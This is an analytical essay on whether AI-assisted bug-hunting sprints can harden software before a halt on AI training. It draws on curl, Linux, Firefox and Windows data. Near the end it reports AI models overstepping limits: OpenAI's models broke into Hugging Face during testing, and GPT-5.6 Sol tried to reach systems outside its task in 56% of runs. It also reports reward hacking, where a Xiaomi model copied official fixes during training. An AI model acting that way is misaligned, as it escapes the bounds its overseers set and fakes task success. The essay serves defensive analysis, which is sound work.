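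When the number of reports returns to normal, then, the stock could be 1,000 or 50. The age of newly found flaws can distinguish the two cases. At λ = 0.1 the average find is ten years old, and at λ = 2 it is six months old. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl's development, proposed this test for the project in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026). He reasoned that if the tools can find nearly everything, curl's developers should soon be fixing only recently introduced flaws. As of 30 April, neither the age of curl's vulnerabilities nor its number of bug fixes had begun to fall, so he concluded that curl was not close to running out of bugs. He also warned that a single project is very weak evidence.

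Lbath and colleagues have a broader measure, which covers the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Between July and October 2026, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old in this software 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of this increase followed the general rise in CVE records, but old bugs' share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues see no sign so far that old bugs are running out in the code they could date. They know the age of most kernel flaws but of only 2 to 3% of the others, so the measure covers a small part of all software.

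The share of old bugs is rising, whereas the example predicts that flaws from before the sprint would fall from 76% of those remaining after a year of sweeping to 27% after two years. This is probably because AI models reach old flaws that earlier tools almost never found, so the surge began with a largely untouched stock. More people were also gaining access to capable models throughout 2026, which would keep the numbers rising even if the stock had started to shrink. The data are therefore good evidence that defenders hadn't exhausted the old stock by October, but weak evidence of its size.

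The Linux kernel gives some idea of what is in that reserve. Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, showed that the number of CVE records fixed per release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. Most of these flaws are lower priority, often in old or obscure drivers, and their impact is often minimal. The reserve may therefore be large, with only a small part of it dangerous.

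Recent findings in curl are consistent with this. In November 2026, curl's developers finished a first assessment of all 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). They confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. No user had ever run into most of the problems. This could mean that serious flaws in curl are becoming rare, but the project had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, and over 90% of the reports it received in recent years were below high severity anyway. Stenberg doesn't expect the number of reports to fall for several months.

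Duplicate reports are better evidence that the stock of bugs within reach is limited. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, a developer who works on kernel security, wrote that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by spring 2026, most of them correct. He added that the list was now getting duplicate reports every day, from different people who had found the same bug with different tools, and that this had never happened before.

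Ecologists use the same kind of overlap to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose two teams search a program independently, each finds 100 flaws, and 20 are the same. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 500. If the number of flaws were practically endless, the two lists would hardly ever overlap. But the teams probably use similar models, which find the same easy flaws, so the real total could be much higher. Duplicates are therefore much better evidence of a limit on what today's models can find than of a limit on how many flaws exist.

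Some practitioners expect the surge to end once defenders have swept existing code. As examples, Lbath and colleagues cite Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, who posted a graph of the expected surge in August; Jonathan Corbet's October report on the 2026 summit of Linux maintainers; and a post by Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who expects things to get much worse before they improve. They cite Stenberg and the security engineer Alex Gaynor for the opposing view that fixing bugs one at a time does not converge. But Stenberg himself writes only that he doesn't know when, or whether, the tools will have found everything.

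The two views are compatible. Defenders could work through the old stock, ending the surge, without ever reaching zero, because programmers would keep adding flaws and the stock would settle at η/λ. Progress requires people to report bugs faster than they write them, and Tarreau wrote that they probably were, and so might be "purging a long backlog". In *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) replied on the Linux news site LWN that this would last only if developers examined new code just as closely before merging it.

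### Flaws in AI-written code

The introduction rate η is the amount of new code multiplied by the number of flaws per unit of code, and AI tools affect both. The amount of new code is growing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel's development, estimated that its last two releases had about 20% more commits (individual changes) than had been usual for years, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. He attributes the rise to AI tools becoming good enough for many people to use.

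If the number of flaws per change stayed the same, a 20% increase in commits would raise η in the example from 100 to 120. Five years after a sprint, with defenders back at their old rate, the stock would be about 580 instead of 502, compared with 895 if η doubled. The real effect could be smaller, because some of the extra commits are presumably fixes for flaws that AI found.

AI has also made it cheap to create whole programs. By November 2026 two projects had rewritten curl in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. One of them used AI agents to turn 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in about three weeks, and reported spending $8,600. During those weeks curl's own developers fixed just over 200 bugs, and Stenberg says none of the rewrites had those fixes. If people start to rely on these rewrites, defenders will have to patch several programs instead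 of one, and fewer users will be looking for problems in each.

There is less evidence on whether AI-written code contains more flaws per change. In the 2025 benchmark, a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities, but the benchmark tested repairs to existing software, so it is weak evidence about new features. Models have also improved a great deal since. Flaws per change can also fall if AI reviews the code before it is merged. An AI tool called Sashiko now reviews every patch sent to the kernel's mailing list. Slashdot reports that Torvalds said its reviews are sometimes poor but quite often find real issues. Such a tool would need to catch only one new flaw in six to cancel a 20% rise in the amount of code.

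Curl's developers also hope for this effect. Stenberg expects that running the new tools during development will "ideally" lead to code with fewer mistakes. His caution is reasonable, since the tools sometimes suggest incomplete or wrong fixes.

During a training halt, existing models would keep writing and reviewing code, so AI's effect on η would stay close to its level when the halt began, whether good or bad. If today's models add more flaws than they catch, the stock of flaws would rise after the sprint unless defenders swept more often. The doubling in the example is a warning rather than a forecast, because nothing in these cases, including the kernel's 20%, comes close to it.

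### Fixing one flaw or removing the whole class

Defenders can also change η itself, by making a whole class of flaw impossible. Gaynor, who now works for Anthropic, gives an example in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, about helping the developers of an old program of a few hundred thousand lines with a flood of vulnerabilities. Over 90% of the vulnerabilities were of two kinds. One was SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. It happens when a program pastes the user's text into a database query, which this program did everywhere.

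The team didn't check the queries one by one. It proceeded in three steps:

1. It wrote a single function that takes the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never treats the data as commands.
2. It changed every query in the program to use that function, often by automatic search and replace.
3. It added an automatic check that rejects any new code that queries the database in another way.

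Within a week or two the team had used the function to fix thousands of vulnerabilities, which did not come back because the check prevented new ones. In the equation, ordinary bug-fixing raises λ for as long as defenders keep at it, while a change like this cuts U at once and then keeps η low with almost no further work. Faghani's full model has a separate term for flaws that disappear in this way, without anyone finding them individually, when developers restructure or retire code.

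Gaynor's example is one program with an unusually uniform problem, but he thinks systemic fixes would work widely. By his count, they could prevent six of the ten most common causes of vulnerabilities attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025, including the top three.

The best large-scale evidence comes from Android. Memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, fell from 76% of the Android platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, after Google moved to languages that prevent them. This implies that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than 90% if the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, and by more than three quarters even if it tripled. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for fifteen proposed defences and rated it strong only for memory-safe languages.

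The benefit is much smaller for curl, which is written in C. Its developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language such as Rust would probably have prevented 14 of them, or 17%. But Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos note that Google and Microsoft have each attributed about 70% of their vulnerabilities to memory errors. Curl's share may be lower because its developers have spent decades removing such errors, leaving mostly logic errors.

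These two shares strongly affect how long a sprint's gains last. In the invented example, suppose that defenders return to their old removal rate after the sprint and developers also stop a class of flaw from entering new code.

| Change to new code | New flaws a year | Stock five years after the sprint | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 502 | 1,000 |
| Removes 17% of new flaws (curl's share) | 83 | 435 | 830 |
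| Removes 70% of new flaws (Google's and Microsoft's share) | 30 | 226 | 300 |

Where memory errors dominate, preventing them keeps most of the sprint's gain for five years without further sweeping. But prevention alone is slow, because old flaws stay in the code until somebody finds them. Without the sprint, the 70% cut would still leave about 725 flaws after five years. People are also now finding many severe bugs in old code, while the strong evidence for memory-safe languages concerns new code.

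Removing classes of flaw from old code is harder. Lbath and colleagues report that models in published research have translated at most a few thousand lines of C into safe Rust. The agents that rewrote curl handled far more code, but it isn't clear that anyone will maintain the result. Stenberg has no plans to adopt it and prefers to keep improving the existing code.

Developers can also delete code that nobody needs. Researchers who removed unused parts of the Linux kernel cut the code exposed to attackers by 50 to 85%. Anthropic used a model on OpenSSH, a widely used remote login program, to remove a fifth of the code that a stranger could reach before logging in. Another Anthropic project used models to prove that 239 entry points in 123 libraries cannot crash, though only for inputs of limited size. Lbath and colleagues rate the evidence for removing exposed code as moderate and the evidence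 for such proofs as weak.

For teams that feel too overloaded with bug reports to do this work, Gaynor recommends accepting slightly slower fixes for individual bugs to stop the same bugs from returning, and making the larger change in small, useful steps. This is good advice for a company with paid developers, but a volunteer who maintains a library for two hours a month can't follow it without help. Providing that help is a better use of a sprint's paid staff than producing more reports.

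The choice between fixing individual flaws and removing whole classes of flaw matters more if a halt is coming. Individual fixes keep their value only if the sweeping continues, which depends on who can still use the models, and who pays, for years afterwards. An automatic check that rejects unsafe queries, or a library in a memory-safe language, goes on working without a model. A planner who expects access to models to shrink after the halt should therefore put more of the sprint into removing classes of flaw, even if it closes fewer individual reports in the first months.

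## Would a stronger model find what the sprint missed?

A sprint's gains can wear off as new code is added, but also while the code stays the same, because a sprint removes only the vulnerabilities that one model could find with the tools and computing power it had. When a better model arrives, both attackers and defenders can find more of the remaining flaws.

Mythos Preview found flaws in FFmpeg and OpenBSD that people and automated tools had missed for 16 and 27 years, respectively. According to Anthropic, the OpenBSD flaw let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A later model may likewise find flaws in code where Mythos Preview found none.

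### Two sweeps of Firefox

Firefox is the best-documented case, because two Anthropic models searched it within a few months of each other and both Anthropic and Mozilla published the counts. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in February 2026, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. The search covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and led to 112 bug reports. Anthropic noted that 22 was more than all sources combined had reported in any month of 2025.

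Then Mozilla tried an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in this first evaluation. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Most of these would have remained if Mozilla had considered Firefox hardened after the February sweep. They included a 15-year-old bug in the handling of one HTML element and a 20-year-old bug in a component that transforms documents.

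The twelvefold increase overstates the difference between the models, though, because Mozilla's methods also improved. After Anthropic's first reports, Mozilla built its own harness, the software that gives a model instructions, tools and a way to test its guesses. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the stronger model and the better harness. Even Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown vulnerabilities once Mozilla ran it in this harness.

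Mozilla's breakdown of April's 423 security fixes helps to separate the model's effect from the harness's. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 bugs and Mozilla found another 111 itself. About a third of those 111 also came from Mythos Preview, but their fixes shipped in other releases. Another third came from other models in the same harness, and the rest came from older techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore accounted for about 308 of April's fixes, and all other models in the harness for about 37. We don't know how long Mozilla ran each model, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but a gap that large makes it unlikely that the harness explains everything.

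*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether public models could find six vulnerabilities linked to Mythos Preview when given the files that contained them. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six, Opus 4.7 one and Kimi K2 none. Six flaws is a very small sample, and the paper warns that the public evidence doesn't separate a model's ability from the effects of its harness and search budget.

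### Is there a last model?

Mozilla thinks stronger models will eventually stop finding new bugs in Firefox. In April it wrote that it had seen no bug in the browser that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Its engineers design Firefox so that people can reason about it, so they expect the defects to be finite and believe that "we can finally find them all". If they are right, a sprint that finds every defect leaves nothing for later models to find.

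The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because Mozilla examined only flaws that Mythos Preview could find, so the sample can't show whether harder ones exist. Mozilla also added the condition that AI-written code mustn't grow beyond what people can understand. In May it wrote that "we haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs", although it was pleased with the trajectory.

### Astra and Chrome

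OpenAI's evaluation of Astra is a later test, on software from a company that had been hardening for months. Google had been in Glasswing since April, and its count of published vulnerabilities had risen steeply. Yet in the results OpenAI published on 1 September, both of Astra's zero-days were in V8, part of Google's Chrome. Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, but OpenAI didn't name either product, so outsiders can't tell whose hardening had missed the flaws.

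Months of AI-assisted work by a wealthy, expert vendor still left flaws for a newer model to find. The V8 test was about known vulnerabilities, which suggests a dedicated search would have found more.

This doesn't show that Google's sweep had missed them. OpenAI didn't say when the flaws entered V8, and Google's developers change that code constantly. Google may not have swept the relevant part with Mythos Preview, or it may have found the flaws and not yet shipped a fix. We also don't know whether Mythos Preview would have found them with the same effort. To settle that, somebody would have to run both models on the same version of the code.

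### Reading code does not clear it

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*. They gave seven models twelve components of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, as Microsoft shipped them in December 2025. Each model had the same output budget and no hints about where to look. GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws, Claude Opus 5 found 56, Grok 4.7 found 25, and the cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, found 4.

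The models mostly found different defects. Of the 248 findings, 110 still worked on the Windows version of September 2026, and these represented 70 separate defects. Only 16 of the 70 appeared in more than one model's list. For 77 of the 110 findings, at least one other model had already read the faulty function and never reported a flaw there. GLM 5.3 found one defect in a function that all six other models had inspected early in their search.

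Running the same model again also helps. Kim and colleagues reran GPT-6 Sol several times with different analysis tools, and it found 76 more defects that no model had found the first time and that still worked in September. Of these, 58 appeared in only one run.

Overlap was higher on simpler code. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and software on one medium-sized program that passes requests to AI models, and confirmed 265 flaws. Only 14.3% of the flaws were unique to one model, but the best pair of runs covered just 60.4%. Two runs of the same model shared between 35% and 83% of their combined finds. The most expensive models raised fewer false reports, but strong cheaper ones found about as many flaws.

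How much a stronger model would add therefore depends on the software. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models on 95 known flaws and pointed each model to the right files. The typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript programs but only 31% of those in C programs, which included curl and the cryptography library OpenSSL. This leaves more for a stronger model to find in large, old C programs than in web applications, and much critical software consists of such C programs.

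### Estimating what is left

The ecologists' method of counting fish also lets defenders estimate how many flaws two sweeps both missed. Suppose one model finds 100 flaws in a program and another, working independently, finds 80, with 40 in common. The second model found 40% of the first one's flaws, so its 80 are probably 40% of the total, which would be 200. In general,

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of flaws on both. The two models together found 100 + 80 − 40 = 140 flaws, so about 60 remain. The formula is called the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, and according to *Context Engineering* (2026) Eick and colleagues applied it to software inspections. A corrected version adds one to each count, so that it still gives an answer when the lists share nothing.

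The formula assumes that the second model is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one found it. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) explains why this assumption, though reasonable for fish, fails for software. A survey of animals misses a species only by chance, but a program's structure can put some bugs out of a searcher's reach. Two models trained in similar ways may both be unable to find the same flaws. Those flaws appear on neither list, so they can't affect the estimate.

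| Flaws neither model can find | Estimated total | True total | Left after both sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 60 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 160 |
| 300 | 200 | 500 | 360 |

The estimate also comes out too low, though by less, when some flaws are merely hard for both models.

In Simecek and colleagues' results, the models' misses overlapped heavily. With four attempts each, the ten models found between 38 and 65 of the 95 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all ten missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 3,000, and we would expect at least one model to find each flaw. Instead, all ten missed the same 11 flaws and found the same 21. This probably understates the shared blind spots, because the 95 flaws were all found by an AI system built by AISLE, the security company that also built the benchmark, so the benchmark couldn't include flaws that no AI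 system has ever found. *QuiLL* (2025) reported a similar pattern in older models, which tended to succeed and fail on the same vulnerabilities.

The estimate can also be too high if the two searchers look for different kinds of flaw and so overlap less than they would by chance. This could matter when one list comes from a model and the other from people. *PROBE* (2026) reports in its subtitle that frontier coding agents find different bugs from those maintainers fix.

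The Windows data allow a rough trial of the formula on real software. Between January and September 2026, Microsoft fixed 228 vulnerabilities that were present in the twelve components in December. The seven models found flaws matching 58 of those fixes, plus the 70 defects that still worked in September, or about 128. The formula gives 228 × 128 / 58, or roughly 500 flaws. Microsoft and the models together had found about 300, so about 200 would remain.

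That figure is very uncertain. Only nine of the 70 surviving defects were in the two most serious classes, and Microsoft may know about some of the minor crashes and have decided not to rush fixes. That would bias the estimate upward, while shared blind spots bias it downward. Still, nine months of fixes by a Glasswing launch partner and seven modern models probably left many flaws in these components.

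### How often two searchers find the same flaw

RAND's pre-AI estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year is now largely outdated. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, wrote in May 2026 that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs reported to the project arrive more than once (Bagnall 2026, in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*). His figure is an impression rather than a count, but it is about six times RAND's.

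The Windows study gives a firmer measure. The models made 64 findings in the two most serious classes, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. By September, Microsoft had repaired the same defect in 48 of the 64 cases, or 75%. The models had no internet access, and Kim and colleagues calculate that at most 27 of all 248 findings could reflect a fix that the model had seen in training. So within nine months, somebody else had also found most of the serious flaws that these models could find.

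RAND's rate comes from valuable flaws that their owners kept secret, which were probably hard to find, while the Windows rate covers flaws easy enough for a commercial model to find. Attackers with such models would also find the easy flaws first, so the Windows rate is the better guide for a sprint. It is encouraging, because Microsoft's fixes had removed most of the serious flaws that an attacker using these seven models would have found in the December version.

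### Do attackers face the same limits?

Supporters of the two-step plan can reasonably reply that, under a training halt that covers everyone, the attacker's best model is one that defenders have had too. If the sprint's model couldn't find a flaw, the attacker's copy can't find it either, and the flaw does no harm until somebody trains a better model.

The reply works for true blind spots, such as the 100 or 300 unfindable flaws in the table, but not for flaws that a model missed by chance. A third sweep as good as the first would find about 30 of the 60 flaws left in the example, and an attacker may need only one. Defenders have to run the extra sweeps before attackers do. Three more sweeps of that quality would cut the 60 flaws to about seven or eight.

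Extra sweeps work better with different models than with one model repeated. In Simecek and colleagues' tests, twelve passes divided among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. The mixture still didn't find the flaws that every model missed, but the halt is supposed to keep those out of attackers' reach.

People could also get more out of existing models during a halt. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave their models better instructions and a map of how the program's functions call one another. The severity-weighted number of flaws found rose by 86% for a small open-weight model and by 36% for a mid-sized one, but only by 2% for GPT-5.5. Other improvements help strong models too. In the Windows tests, GPT-6 Sol found 43 of its 116 flaws in the last third of its budget, with no sign of running out, and better commercial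 analysis tools raised its count by about a fifth. An attacker who searched longer or used better tools than the sprint did could therefore find flaws it missed, without any new training.

Defenders can make the same improvements, and a vendor of closed software, who has the full source code, should do better than an attacker who has only the finished program. GPT-6 Sol found 37% fewer flaws in Windows when Kim and colleagues removed the symbols, the names that show what each part of a program does. It found 67% fewer without the tool that turns machine code back into readable code. Maintainers of open-source software have no such advantage, since attackers can read the same source code.

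Skilled people are another exception. If Mozilla is right that Mythos Preview finds what an elite researcher could find, such a researcher may also find some things the model doesn't. A halt to AI training doesn't stop researchers from looking. But there were few people this skilled before 2026 and there still are, so they mainly threaten valuable targets.

The weakest part of the reply is its assumption that nobody trains a stronger model. A single developer that kept training, in secret or in a country outside the agreement, would find flaws that no defender could see. How soon others could build or obtain such a model also affects the timing of the halt. But models stronger than the sprint's may already exist when the halt begins, because laboratories hold models they haven't released. OpenAI was already testing Astra in August, when most defenders had weaker models. If Mythos Preview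 is the last model a sprint uses while Astra exists, anyone who steals or misuses Astra can still find flaws the sprint missed.

The sprint's last sweep should therefore use the strongest model anyone has trained, including unreleased ones, under whatever controls its developer needs. Defenders could first try it on a sample of code that weaker models had already swept repeatedly. The number of new serious flaws it found would be a better test of the sprint than another pass of the old model, which could find nothing just because it misses the same flaws each time.

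Some hardening should keep its value even if the halt fails. Researchers had reported several ways to break out of Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates behind JavaScript objects. Mozilla changed the browser so that its privileged part freezes its prototypes by default, rather than fixing each route separately. Mozilla's engineers later saw many attempts to escape this way in the logs of their AI searches, and the change had blocked them all. The protection didn't depend on anyone finding each flaw first, so a stronger model would have to defeat the design itself.

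## Does the sprint speed up the capability the halt is meant to stop?

A hardening sprint would work against the plan if it helped somebody build the stronger model that the halt is meant to prevent. Using a model doesn't do that by itself. When Mozilla uses Mythos Preview to look for bugs in Firefox, the model's weights stay the same, so finding bugs doesn't make it better at finding more. A later model benefits only if somebody uses something from the sprint in its training.

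Confirmed flaws and their fixes could serve as training exercises for models, and defensive programmes could bring developers money and political support for the next model. A sprint could also increase the danger without improving any model, because attackers can learn from published fixes where the flaws were, and a test of a model's hacking ability can end in a real break-in. A training halt would make the exercises and the money much less useful, but attackers could still study published fixes and developers could still test existing models.

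### Vulnerabilities as training exercises

Reinforcement learning needs many tasks that can be graded automatically, and each vulnerability that has already been fixed supplies one. A trainer can give the model the old version of a program and reward it for finding an input that crashes that version but not the fixed one. The trainer can also use the same vulnerability to teach the model to exploit the flaw or write the patch.

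Defensive work already supplies material for testing and training AI on security tasks. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' security skills, builds its tasks from the findings of Google's OSS-Fuzz, which had uncovered more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects by May 2025. Benchmarks can also be used for training. *Mastermind* (2026) used CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 projects, to train a planner that proposes strategies. The planner's reward depended on how far a separate, unchanged model got with those strategies.

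At least one commercial developer, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, also trains its models on cyber tasks. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the reinforcement-learning tasks for its latest models, and coding made up 68% (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). Each training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, so if the mix was the same at every step, about 1,000 of the roughly 25,000 attempts in each step were at cyber tasks.

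Xiaomi also found that a published fix can spoil an exercise. In ordinary bug-repair tasks, its model sometimes downloaded a newer version of the program and copied the official fix instead of writing its own. Xiaomi had to delete the later history of each project, cut off network access and repeatedly run a separate agent to search for remaining leaks until it found none. Turning thousands of public fixes into useful exercises therefore takes a good deal of engineering, though AI agents can increasingly do this work.

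*CyberFactory* (2026) gives the best measure of what such training achieves. It turned public CVE records, which exist to help defenders, into automatically checked tasks, had a teacher model attempt them, and trained an open-weight model, OpenAegis, on the successful attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce vulnerabilities, OpenAegis solved 58.1% of tasks on the first try with an hour for each, compared with 29.6% for Qwen 3.5, the model it started from.

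This is strong evidence that defensive findings can improve a model's cyber skills, but much weaker evidence that the 2026 sprints are doing so, because none of these projects reports training on Glasswing's findings. Trainers also had the 13,000 OSS-Fuzz flaws before the sprints began, along with nearly 40,000 CVE records from the first ten months of 2025 alone. They didn't need defenders' records, since *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes an automatic way to turn public puzzles from hacking competitions into training environments.

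The flaws found in the sprint could still be more useful for training a model than older ones. Many of them went unnoticed through years of testing, so they make harder exercises, which a model needs to keep improving once it has mastered the easy ones. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the 2026 findings and one without.

If everyone observes the halt, nobody trains on this material and it does no harm. It matters if a developer breaks the halt, or if the halt still lets people add skills to existing open-weight models, as *CyberFactory* did. Defenders could publish fixes without the inputs that trigger the flaws, which would leave trainers with more work to do. But people who maintain other copies of the code use those inputs to check their own patches.

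### Money and political support

Defensive programmes give AI companies paying customers for strong cyber models. Once Glasswing's free credits ran out, participants were to pay Anthropic $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and $125 per million output tokens. This is five times the price of Claude Opus 5, the general-purpose model that Anthropic released in July 2026. Security professionals in the wider programme get new models as they are released, so a halt would take away part of what they expect.

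Patchlight has the same conflict with a halt, because it depends on defenders having each new generation of models. Its incentives would also help developers build those generations, because they include faster government approval of data centres, where developers could train a stronger model. Brundage also notes that the AI use he wants companies to provide would cost them much less than its $1 billion annual price, because they sell it at a profit.

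The market may grow well beyond these programmes. Pesoli and colleagues argue that AI lets many more defenders pay for work that only rich vendors and elite teams used to afford, such as searching large codebases and preparing fixes. They report that Google alone paid outside researchers more than $17 million for valid reports in 2025, over 40% more than in 2024. But that is a small sum for Google, and most of it was for work by people.

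It is hard to show that income from defenders pays for any particular training run, and developers have larger markets than security. The customer testimonials in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* are nearly all about coding, finance, law and other office work, although Anthropic also says there that the model trails its best one on cybersecurity. A developer that lost all its security customers would still have good commercial reasons to train the next model.

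The sprint probably speeds up capability more through political support than through money. In the 1 September post announcing that it had restarted a large training run, OpenAI called helping defenders a central pillar of its approach to safety. Two weeks earlier, it had said it expected models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. By that reasoning, every new model is a reason to build a stronger one, and defenders would never reach a point where a halt was safe.

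A sprint can also build support for a halt, since a bank that has seen a model find hundreds of flaws in its systems has a reason to worry about the next model. We can't tell which effect is larger from the statements of companies that sell the models. A planner could reduce the conflict between the sprint and the halt by paying for the sprint with public money and setting in advance its end date and the last model it will use, so that no contract depends on a newer one.

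### What a published fix gives attackers

In demonstrations, models have turned published fixes into exploits within hours. During a sprint, developers publish many more fixes than usual, so attackers have more to study.

If attackers were already exploiting this at scale, we would expect the time from disclosure to attack to be falling, but public records show no fall so far. The median delay between a CVE record and CISA's listing of the flaw as exploited has stayed at two to five days since 2022. Lbath and colleagues also found that CISA listed 24 to 30% of each year's entries as exploited on or before the day of the CVE record, with no trend. In 2026, public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

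Mandiant's figures suggest the opposite, since its average time from a patch to the first observed attack has fallen from two months to less than zero, meaning that on average the attack now comes before the patch. But Lbath and colleagues point out that the average had already fallen to 5 days by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. AI may have contributed to the later fall, but it can't explain most of the change.

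The CISA record is reassuring only up to a point, for three reasons:

- The 2026 figure covers CVE records published up to mid-July, and the NCSC dates the marked rise in attacks with AI agents from September.
- The clock starts when the CVE record appears. In open-source projects the fix itself may already be public by then, so an attacker could start earlier without the record showing it.
- Attackers may have had little need to speed up. Even silent automatic updates can take weeks to reach half of the vulnerable machines, so an attacker who needs five days already arrives before most of the patches.

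The number of attacks may therefore be a better warning sign than their speed, because easier exploit-writing would let attackers use many more flaws. Mosk found no such increase, though his data end too early to settle the question.

Pesoli and colleagues give reasons to doubt that cheaper bug-finding helps attackers proportionally. A bug that crashes a program may not yield a reliable exploit, and an exploit that works reliably in a laboratory may fail against a well-defended target. In 2024 one buyer reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for working zero-day attacks on iPhones, because turning a flaw into such an attack was difficult. Most criminals don't need anything so expensive. In Verizon's 2025 report on breaches, attackers got in with stolen passwords slightly more often than by exploiting vulnerabilities. By Verizon's next report, exploiting vulnerabilities had become the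 most common way in, which weakens that argument a little.

Models have also become better at the difficult step. The open-weight GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison, it developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Anyone can now run a model of that quality against a public fix, and halting the training of new models won't change this.

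The published fixes are therefore a real drawback of the sprint, but public evidence doesn't yet show attackers using them faster. The remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it. Ideally, vendors would deploy fixes before the code became public, but Lbath and colleagues list that as an unsolved problem.

### Accidents in testing

To know whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers have to test how well it can attack, and these tests are themselves risky. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such testing in July 2026, and that every major laboratory had recently disclosed cyber incidents. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Mythos 5.1 that disclosures about how models behave in cyber evaluations had increased its uncertainty.

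The incident proves that the danger exists, but it is weak evidence about sprints, because OpenAI was measuring capability at the time, not searching for flaws on a defender's behalf. Still, the two activities are similar enough to cause concern, because both give a capable model tools and tell it to look for weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues run their searches in containers cut off from the internet and other systems, but as hundreds of organisations start similar searches, some will probably be less careful.

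This risk doesn't make the next model arrive sooner. OpenAI stopped some training after the incident and says meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work monitored. If anything, an accident during the sprint would bring the halt forward.

Developers can also reduce the risk. In a later test modelled on the incident, with cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach systems outside its task in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a test based on one known accident may not show how a model would cause a different one.

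### Is cyber ability a by-product of general ability?

The sprint's effect on training matters much less if cyber ability comes with general ability anyway. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill to general improvement rather than cyber training. This is plausible because fixing an ordinary bug involves much of the same work as finding a vulnerability. In both, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess how it could go wrong, and run it to check. Coding tasks such as bug fixing made up most of Xiaomi's reinforcement learning, and other developers have strong commercial reasons to train on them heavily.

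If Anthropic is right, cancelling the sprint would not slow the capability's growth, and a halt on "cyber training" would not slow it much either. An effective halt would have to cover the coding assistants and office tools that bring AI developers much of their income, which would make it far more expensive than a halt limited to security.

Beren, a blogger who works on training models, suggested the opposite in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), posted four days after Anthropic's announcement. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model seriously trained on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. Attacks suit that method because there is a huge amount of software to practise on and success is easy to check. He also takes the results as a sign of targeted training, since the model improved enormously in cybersecurity, substantially in software engineering and less elsewhere.

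He also worries about safety work, because Anthropic had been testing its models' cyber abilities for years and so already had environments it could turn into training tasks. At Anthropic, Carlini and colleagues regularly run models against about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection and grade the worst crash on a five-step scale. A trainer could use that grade as a reward with little change. If a developer did that, its safety tests would help produce the capability they measure.

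Beren calls his post highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He doesn't mention that Carlini and colleagues had already denied training the model explicitly for these capabilities. His account could be right only if that denial were false or meant very narrowly.

### Opus 5 as a test

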